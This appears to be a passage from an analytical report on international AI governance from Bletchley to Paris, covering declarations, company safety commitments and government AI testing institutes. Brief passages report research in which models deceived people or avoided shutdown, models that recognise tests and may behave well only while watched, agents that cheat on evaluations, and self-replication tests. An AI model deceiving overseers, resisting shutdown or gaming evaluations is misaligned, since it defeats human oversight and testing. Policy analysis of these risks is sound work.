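British officials were blunter when they did not need other governments' consent. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists "loss of control" among the dangers that participants considered particularly pressing. In his closing remarks, published as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) mentioned the risk of "losing control of AI completely" and then described the declaration as an international statement about "the nature of all those risks". The other governments had endorsed only the declaration's milder wording. On the scale for strength of wording, the declaration reaches catastrophic harm and goes part of the way to loss of control.

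### The promises

The governments resolved to do five things:

- work together, through existing international bodies and future summits, to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI and "as appropriate act" on them;
- build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and keep it current as AI improves;
- develop their own policies to deal with the risks, which could differ from country to country;
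- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- continue a global dialogue on AI and meet again in 2024.

The governments asked more of the companies, which they said had "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing. But they only encouraged the companies to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

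The declaration sets no limit on any model and no budget for the research, and the only date it gives is the year of the next meeting. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. The governments also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which a minister who preferred not to regulate could cite. The declaration therefore belongs near the bottom of the second level of the scale for obligation, which is promising work on a problem. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was also modest, but anyone could later check whether a country had made the cuts it promised. It is harder to tell whether a government has acted "as appropriate".

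### Who agreed, and who stayed for the testing plan

All 28 countries at the summit endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
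| Middle East and Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

Russia is the most notable absentee. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who said Beijing was ready to help build an international "governance framework" for AI, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post (2023).

The British government wanted China at the summit but not at every session. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions in which like-minded countries would work together. Forrest and Devlin reported beforehand that the Chinese would not be invited to the second day at all. But Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, and Trisha Ray, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, later wrote in *Rival powers agree that AI poses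 new risks* (2023) that Wu did attend closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, although nobody acknowledged it publicly at the time. The hosts may have changed their minds, or admitted Wu to only some meetings.

The second day's main agreement, a plan for governments to test new AI models, did not include China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The governments planned to ensure that outsiders tested frontier models from their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. Where they safely could, they would share the results with other countries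 where a company planned to release the model. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the companies' commitment as non-binding, but it was more definite than anything in the declaration.

The smaller group therefore made firmer promises. The testing plan did not include China, India, Brazil or any signatory from Africa or the Middle East. There was a practical reason to leave China out. Testing whether a model can help someone break into computers or make a pathogen reveals information that officials would not want a rival to have, and the companies would have been reluctant to give a Chinese agency access to their models. The Americans and the Soviets had a similar problem in 1946, when neither could accept inspections that exposed its secrets. In 2023 the hosts avoided it by agreeing with China only on a general description of the danger and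 limiting the testing of models to friendly countries.

### What the main signatories did that week

US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The order was meant to give the government more oversight of AI systems that could threaten national security, the economy, public health or safety, according to *US Vice President Harris to call for action on threats from AI* (2023), a Reuters report. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests, but it did not forbid them to release a dangerous model. The order's definition of such models included those that could evade human control by deception, so American officials had put a form of loss of control into a domestic rule in the same week that they accepted a vaguer phrase at the summit.

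Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States at the summit. On its first day, she gave a speech at the American embassy in London. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". That is stronger than anything in the declaration, although both of her examples involved misuse. She then argued that other harms "also feel existential" to the people who suffer them, such as an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father who is wrongly jailed after a biased facial-recognition match. She also asked whether mass disinformation was not existential for democracy.

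Harris had good reason to want governments to deal with the "full spectrum" of AI risks, since her three individual cases were serious injustices that were already happening. But none of them is an existential risk in the scientists' sense. If "existential" covers a wrongful arrest as well as the end of the human race, two governments can both call AI an existential threat and mean quite different problems. Her speech also suggested that Washington did not intend to follow Britain's agenda. She used it to announce an American AI safety institute, which some British commentators thought stole attention from Sunak's. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, was less bothered, since the White House had said that the two institutes would work together.

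Two weeks before the summit, China published its own proposal for governing AI. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's network of overseas infrastructure projects (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador asked the UN to circulate it to the General Assembly. That gave the initiative a much larger audience than the 28 countries at Bletchley, including many countries with no advanced AI of their own.

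The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) overlaps with the Bletchley Declaration in several places. It describes AI's risks as "unpredictable", calls for testing based on levels of risk, and asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention extinction or catastrophe. The two documents differ most on access to the technology. China wanted all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size or "social system", and it opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. This was plainly a complaint about American controls on chip exports, which Washington had tightened on 17 October, the day before Xi Jinping announced the initiative. China also supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The Bletchley Declaration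 contains nothing on export controls and creates no such institution. China endorsed it without giving up any of these demands or winning concessions on them from the United States.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and designed it mainly around the uses of AI, with stricter rules for systems that affect people's jobs, safety or rights. By the time of the summit, negotiators were arguing over whether to add duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and the deal they reached in December 2023 included such duties. The final Act also repeats the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in a recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles. This is one of the few places where the declaration's wording can be traced into law, though the EU would probably have passed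 the Act without the summit.

A group of Chinese and Western researchers had already agreed on a much stronger text than the declaration. They met in October at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, at the invitation of Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their statement appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published the day before the summit. In English it reads "we believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses a word that means "will" instead of "may".

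The scientists wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also called for clear red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, and asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council about extinction, was among the 19 signatories. Several of the Chinese signatories attended the summit. Meyer noted that their position was not "the official Chinese line just yet" but thought it might indicate where that line was heading.

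Their agreement shows that American and Chinese experts could describe the danger in the same words, existential risk included. It is weaker evidence about their governments. Yao and Russell did not have to worry about export controls, military planning or the profits of national companies, and signing cost them little. None of the 2023 texts that named extinction or existential risk had a government behind it:

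| Text | Who agreed to it | Gravest danger named | What it called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 30 May | Scientists, company heads and others | Extinction | Making the risk a global priority |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October | China | "Unpredictable risks" | Human control, equal rights to AI, talks at the UN |
| Ditchley statement, 31 October | 19 Chinese and Western experts | Existential risk | Registration, audits, red lines and shutdowns |
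| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm, with "issues of control" | Joint research and more meetings |
| Testing statement, 2 November | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Risks to national security, safety and society | Government-backed tests of new models |

### A breakthrough or a vague compromise

In *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the British government called the declaration a "world-first agreement". Sunak said that some people had told him not to invite the Chinese and others had told him he would never get an agreement with them, but "both were wrong". In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that consensus among countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China revealed "far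 more room for agreement than is often perceived". He added that the test would be whether they cooperated on concrete steps.

Others thought everyone could sign the declaration because it required so little of them. Meyer called it a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals" and found few firm commitments in it, but he still considered it a promising start. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described it as a "statement of intent".

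The wording gives the optimists some support. In July the American representative at the Security Council had not mentioned control of AI, and in November his government endorsed a sentence about it. China had been willing to talk about control in July, but in its own terms and at the UN, where it has a veto and many sympathetic listeners. At Bletchley it accepted the vocabulary of Western AI researchers, including "frontier" and "alignment", in a document drafted by a close American ally. The setting may partly explain these shifts, since diplomats at the Security Council usually talk about war and terrorism. But drafters who only wanted to please everyone could have covered just bias, privacy and the benefits of AI. They included a paragraph that singles out the most capable general-purpose models and warns of catastrophe, and both Washington and Beijing accepted it.

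The sceptics have the stronger case on obligations, because the declaration seems to have required nothing new of its signatories except attending another meeting. The United States could keep restricting chips, China could keep trying to catch up, the EU could finish its AI law, and Britain could decline to write one. Truss had predicted that China would not abide by whatever it signed, but the declaration contained almost nothing that China could have violated.

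Even the passage on control is open to interpretation, because "human intent" could mean the intent of the user, the developer or the state. A Chinese regulator might picture a model that upholds "core socialist values", while an engineer in California might picture one that doesn't deceive its operators.

The British chair's summary records proposals on which the participants did not agree. Several participants thought that governments would eventually have to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Some suggested treating advanced models as dangerous until their developers proved them safe, at least above a certain level of capability. Others wanted governments to test models during training, or to require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Any of these measures could have stopped or delayed a profitable product. The participants put them off to later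 summits in South Korea and France, and in the meantime approved a scientific report chaired by Bengio and the work of the new safety institutes.

### The countries outside the room

Before the summit began, critics had complained of what the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, called "a narrow cast list and a doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". The 28 countries made up about a seventh of the UN's membership, and only three of them were African. Mozambique, which in July had been the only government to propose a treaty if AI turned out to be an existential risk, was not there. Neither was Ghana, which had told the Security Council that all UN members had "an equal stake" in how AI developed.

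Hall and Ray gave the hosts credit for including governments such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda. They mainly criticized the selection of participants from outside government. Most of the research institutions came from Europe and the United States, and technology companies often funded them. These participants received their invitations a month or less before the event, and a British visa took three weeks on average, so researchers from poorer countries had little chance of attending.

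Hall and Ray also objected to the agenda. They thought American technology companies had helped shift the discussion toward existential and catastrophic risk and away from immediate problems such as election disinformation and copyright. In their view, 27 countries (their count) may have found it easier to unite over "nebulous long-term risks" than over disputes in which someone would have to give way. They have a point, because a government can deplore a future catastrophe without upsetting any voter or company today. But if the remotest dangers were the easiest to agree on, one would expect the declaration to mention extinction, and it does not. Instead, it lists many present-day concerns, including bias, privacy and human rights. The governments found these easy to name too, and promised as little about them as about the long-term risks.

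The hosts wrote in their summary that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but that work on frontier AI was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. The British press release emphasised the signatories from Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners also announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The declaration refers to the digital divide and to helping developing countries build their own capacity.

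This money for African projects was a better answer to the charge of neglect than to the charge of exclusion, because it did not give African governments a say in which dangers the next summit would discuss. The hosts could reasonably have replied that loss of control is a problem for the countries that build frontier models, and that nearly all of those were at Bletchley. The Montreal Protocol also began with a limited membership, but its fund and trade restrictions gave poorer countries reasons to join later. The Bletchley signatories offered outsiders little reason to join, though they had promised to extend their cooperation on frontier AI to "further countries". New Zealand, which signed in October 2024, is the only later signatory on the British government's list.

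## 2024: the institutions built after Bletchley and what became of them

The governments at Bletchley had promised to meet again in 2024, and South Korea and Britain hosted the meeting in Seoul on 21 and 22 May. Ministers there made the first joint attempt to describe what an AI system that escapes human oversight might do. China sent a delegation to some of the meetings but signed nothing.

### The Seoul texts

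The leaders' session brought together friendly governments: the G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published their declaration with the summit's other texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It is milder than the Bletchley Declaration. The leaders gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety, and they mentioned a "broad range of risks" but no catastrophe. They also wanted to promote "democratic values", a phrase Western governments often use to set themselves apart from China.

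The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU went much further. They agreed that a frontier model could pose "severe risks" if it helped terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This was much more specific than the "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration. On the scale for strength of wording, their statement came close to loss of control, but they didn't say that people might become unable to stop such a system or mention extinction.

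The governments also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as work for "the coming months". If governments agreed in advance on the safeguards a model able to replicate itself would need before release, its developer would face the same requirement everywhere. Without such an agreement, each company or country could set its own threshold and change it when a competitor got ahead. When the Paris summit took place in February 2025, the governments had not agreed on any thresholds.

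China attended the ministers' meetings but took no part in the agreements, according to MLex (2024), a news service that covers regulation. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join the ministers' statement either, while Mexico and New Zealand joined it without having endorsed the declaration. Ireland's absence probably means little, since the EU signed. China's absence from the agreements matters more because its developers were the main rivals of American companies, which would be reluctant to stop at a threshold that Chinese companies could ignore.

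China, which had accepted vague wording about control in 2023, may have had reasons besides the more precise wording to reject the ministers' statement six months later. The statement gave AI safety institutes a "unique role" in international cooperation, and China had no official institute at the time. China also preferred to negotiate at the UN, and the smaller group of leaders had already set the summit's direction without it.

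### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A week earlier, on 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva for the first talks between their governments devoted to AI. President Biden and President Xi had agreed to hold the talks when they met in California in November 2023. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

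When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments. The agreement was narrow but concerned a grave danger, and it came four months after China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

The agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons probably required little sacrifice from Washington or Beijing. The United States, Britain and France had already said in 2022 that they would do so, so only China's agreement was new, and no leader is known to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Nuclear command systems are also among a government's most closely held secrets, and the statement included no way to check them. Even the meaning of "human control" is uncertain. A president with a few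 minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack would formally make the decision, but might have no time to question the warning. The statement also did not cover the main concern at Bletchley, frontier models outside the nuclear forces. Washington and Beijing opened a new dialogue on AI in 2026.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, and each country co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March after about four months of negotiation, had more than 120 co-sponsors. It called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and warned that badly designed or malicious systems could worsen discrimination, damage human rights and cause accidents. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors, urged richer countries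 to help poorer ones build their own AI capacity.

The drafters avoided a dispute by leaving out what the great powers disagreed about. Both resolutions apply only to non-military uses of AI. Neither mentions extinction, catastrophe or people losing control of AI, and neither creates a new body with powers over the technology. China's text calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment. A Chinese diplomat could present that as criticism of American chip controls, but the resolution didn't name the controls, so the United States could support it without lifting them.

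The Assembly can adopt a resolution without a vote if no country objects strongly enough to ask for one, so adoption doesn't mean that all 193 members hold the view expressed. The Seoul leaders nevertheless welcomed the March resolution as having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". Governments had accepted that AI needs safeguards, but they had not said whether these should protect people from a biased hiring program or from a system that nobody can switch off.

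### The companies' promises

The most demanding promise at Seoul came from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it measured the risks of its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's announcement.

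Refusing to build a profitable model would be a costly limit, the third level on the scale for obligation, and no government had accepted anything similar. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and no outsider could overrule it. Under the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments*, companies would proceed only if "they assess" that the remaining risks were low enough.

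The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit. Four more had joined by then, and MLex (2025) noted the growing number of Chinese signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows that twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by March 2025, including ten of the original 16. Six had published none: France's Mistral AI, the American company Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices. The total was still twelve in December 2025, when METR updated its comparison in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

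The frameworks contain some of what the ministers had asked for. METR found that the early ones all set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or replicate autonomously. In December 2025, however, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. The companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, the most burdensome part of the Seoul promise.

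Some companies were also slow to keep their promises. xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before it published a detailed account of the safety tests. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them. The commitments were worded loosely enough that both sides could find some support in the text.

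Two leading companies have since made their restraint depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell short. It would now consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This reasoning is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose its customers without making the world much safer. The same reasoning leads governments to refuse limits their rivals have not accepted, and the Seoul commitments were an attempt to avoid this problem by having everyone promise at once.

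Part of the promise is now law. A California statute of September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU has a code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, and loss of control is among the risks it covers. A company that signed at Seoul and lost interest may therefore still need a framework to do business in California or Europe. China's signatories face no such duty at home, although 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments through a national industry association in December 2024.

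### Britain's institute

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute just before the Bletchley summit. According to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), its original concerns included chemical and biological weapons and humanity losing control of a superintelligence. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. It ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech and did not mention loss of control. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

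The evidence mostly supports him. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited a warning from scientists that the risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and described the institute as critical to dealing with both. The institute later set up a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also continued to test whether models could copy themselves on to other computers, one of the dangers ministers listed at Seoul. In its tests of the skills this requires, the best models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute stressed that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to manage the whole process in the real world.

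The UK's AI Security Institute has also survived political change. The Conservative government that founded it lost power in July 2024, and Labour kept it. In July 2026 a new prime minister abolished the technology ministry it belonged to. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and engagement with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Institute for Government thought the ministry had made sense and regretted its abolition, but the change put the AI Security Institute closer to the centre of power. The UK government's page *AI Security Institute* still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI".

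### America's institute

The American institute has fared much worse. Under Biden it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let it test their models before release, and it examined some of those models with its British counterpart. After President Trump returned to office, his administration left it out of the American delegation to Paris. Officials then considered calling it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed "safety" from the name when he announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

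Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the centre's new tasks, which include evaluating models from the United States and its adversaries and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not on that list, and it would be hard to add as a "demonstrable" risk because no such catastrophe has happened. The staff have still done some relevant work, including a post on the centre's research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

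The centre gained access to more models in May 2026, when it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework under which companies would share powerful new models with the government before releasing them, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The president had dismissed his predecessor's approach to AI safety, but his administration's policy was now quite like the testing plan that ten countries and ten companies endorsed at Bletchley.

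But the public has seen less and less of the results. The administration told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the testing framework was still unpublished in September. If the reports stay secret, other governments cannot use them to judge how dangerous a model is, and outside scientists cannot check whether the tests were any good.

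The centre is also small and unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. By then the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI".

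In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics feared that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, according to an Associated Press story republished by ABC News. They could both be right, because a testing body that reports to the president may be able to delay a dangerous model but may also find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses him.

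### The network of institutes

At Seoul, the leaders had also announced that they aimed to link the institutes. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In their mission statement, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance for interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. China was not a member, and Kenya was the only member from Africa.

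The members began by testing models together. American, British and Singaporean specialists led a trial exercise in November 2024, using an openly available model from Meta. A second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. A third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* list every member of the network except the United States as participants.

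The United States stayed in the network, though, and sent a representative to a meeting of its directors in July 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. That December, after another meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government explained in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities", and announced that Britain would be its coordinator. The United States had been the first chair. Removing "safety" from the name may well have made it easier for Washington to stay.

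The network completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing benchmarks, recording results and making tests comparable. The guide also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. If two institutes test the same model but one gives it better tools and more attempts, that institute may find that the model can break into a protected network while the other finds that it cannot. Governments would need to settle such differences before they could enforce a shared threshold.

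The guide builds partly on an American document, so the United States still influences the network's methods. All ten members remained and planned to work on testing agents next. But they have never been required to act on test results. Even if every institute in the network concluded that a model could evade human oversight, their governments could still let the developer release it.

### The International AI Safety Report

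The participants at Bletchley had also approved a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. It summarises the research without recommending policies. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what goes into it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summaries line by line. Bengio's team can therefore publish faster and more frankly, but governments have less reason to feel bound by the conclusions.

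The experts have described loss of control somewhat differently in each edition:

| Edition | Panel nominated by | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities; experts disagree on how plausible the danger is and when it might arise |
| First full report, January 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Current systems still lack the capabilities; some experts think it implausible in the next several years, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention |
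| Second full report, February 2026 | More than 30 countries and international organisations, without the United States | Systems show early signs of the capabilities but cannot operate alone for long enough; expert opinion still varies widely |

The judgment about existing systems changed more between the first two full editions than the disagreement about future systems did. Much of the disagreement about future systems is over how to interpret experiments. Researchers have put models in situations where deceiving people or avoiding shutdown would help them reach a goal, and some models have done so. Sceptics think artificial scenarios with leading instructions are weak evidence of how a model would behave in ordinary use. Other experts reply that more capable systems will meet similar situations in the real world. Experts also disagree about whether safety research and human oversight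 will improve as quickly as the models.

The 2026 edition found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which should worry the institutes. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested, in which case a good result proves less than it appears to. The field was moving so quickly that the team also published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, instead of waiting for the next full report.

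Both leading AI powers helped oversee the first full report. China nominated Yi Zeng, who in 2023 had warned the Security Council about human extinction, and the United States nominated a Commerce Department official. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, but China, which had stayed out of the Seoul agreements, continued to support it.

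## 2025: the Paris summit and the change of American policy

On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Neither he nor his cabinet had played any part in the Bletchley Declaration. Britain also had new leaders, since Labour had replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. Both governments refused to sign the statement of the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February.

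### France widens the agenda

The Bletchley summit had focused on the most capable models and the severe harm they might do. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and added jobs, energy, open models and, above all, investment to the agenda. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe.

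Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had welcomed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, was dismayed by the Paris summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he recalled that delegates heard existential risk dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onward. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks hurriedly arranged their own sessions in hotels around Paris. Discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

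Some of these changes answered fair complaints that Bletchley had invited too few people and paid too much attention to hypothetical dangers. People from more than 100 countries came to Paris, and seven African countries signed the statement there, compared with three at Bletchley. France also had commercial reasons to change the subject. Its leading developer, Mistral AI, competes with far richer American companies, and France was courting investors it did not want to frighten. But Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that speakers said little about AI's present harms either, so critics who had wanted more attention to bias or fraud got little.

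### What the statement left out

The signatories set six priorities, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They wanted AI to be widely accessible, trustworthy, innovative, good for workers and sustainable, and they wanted more international cooperation on governing it. They gave safety one short paragraph, in which they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", meaning roughly the danger of fakes and falsehoods.

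The statement does not mention catastrophic harm or AI systems that people cannot control. It falls back to "risks", the lowest level on the scale for strength of wording, although 22 of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration signed it. Its promises were a little more concrete than Bletchley's, but they concerned other matters, such as a platform for AI in the public interest and an observatory to track AI's energy use.

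According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Times* reported during the summit that the United States had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If the report is right, the drafters ignored two of the three demands, because the final text mentions both the environment and the UN. They left out existential risk, but so had the drafters at Bletchley, and the French hosts had shown no desire to include it.

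Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, which runs business events on sustainability, counted 61 countries, perhaps because some joined late. China and India both signed. China had stayed out of the Seoul agreements, but the Paris statement suited it better. The statement dealt with digital divides and capacity building, did not mention "democratic values", and listed China's own World AI Conference among the next milestones. Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye signed at Bletchley but are not on Canada's list.

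### Two refusals for different reasons

A British spokesperson said that the government "agreed with much" of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, found it hard to tell which part of the statement the government disagreed with.

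LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street denied following the Americans. Its explanation is partly believable. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly all mental work), "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided no matter what. A government that believed this had good reason to find the Paris text thin. But three days after Britain declined to sign, Kyle renamed its AI Safety Institute without mentioning loss of control, and the government badly wanted a trade deal with Washington. It could also have signed the statement and published its reservations.

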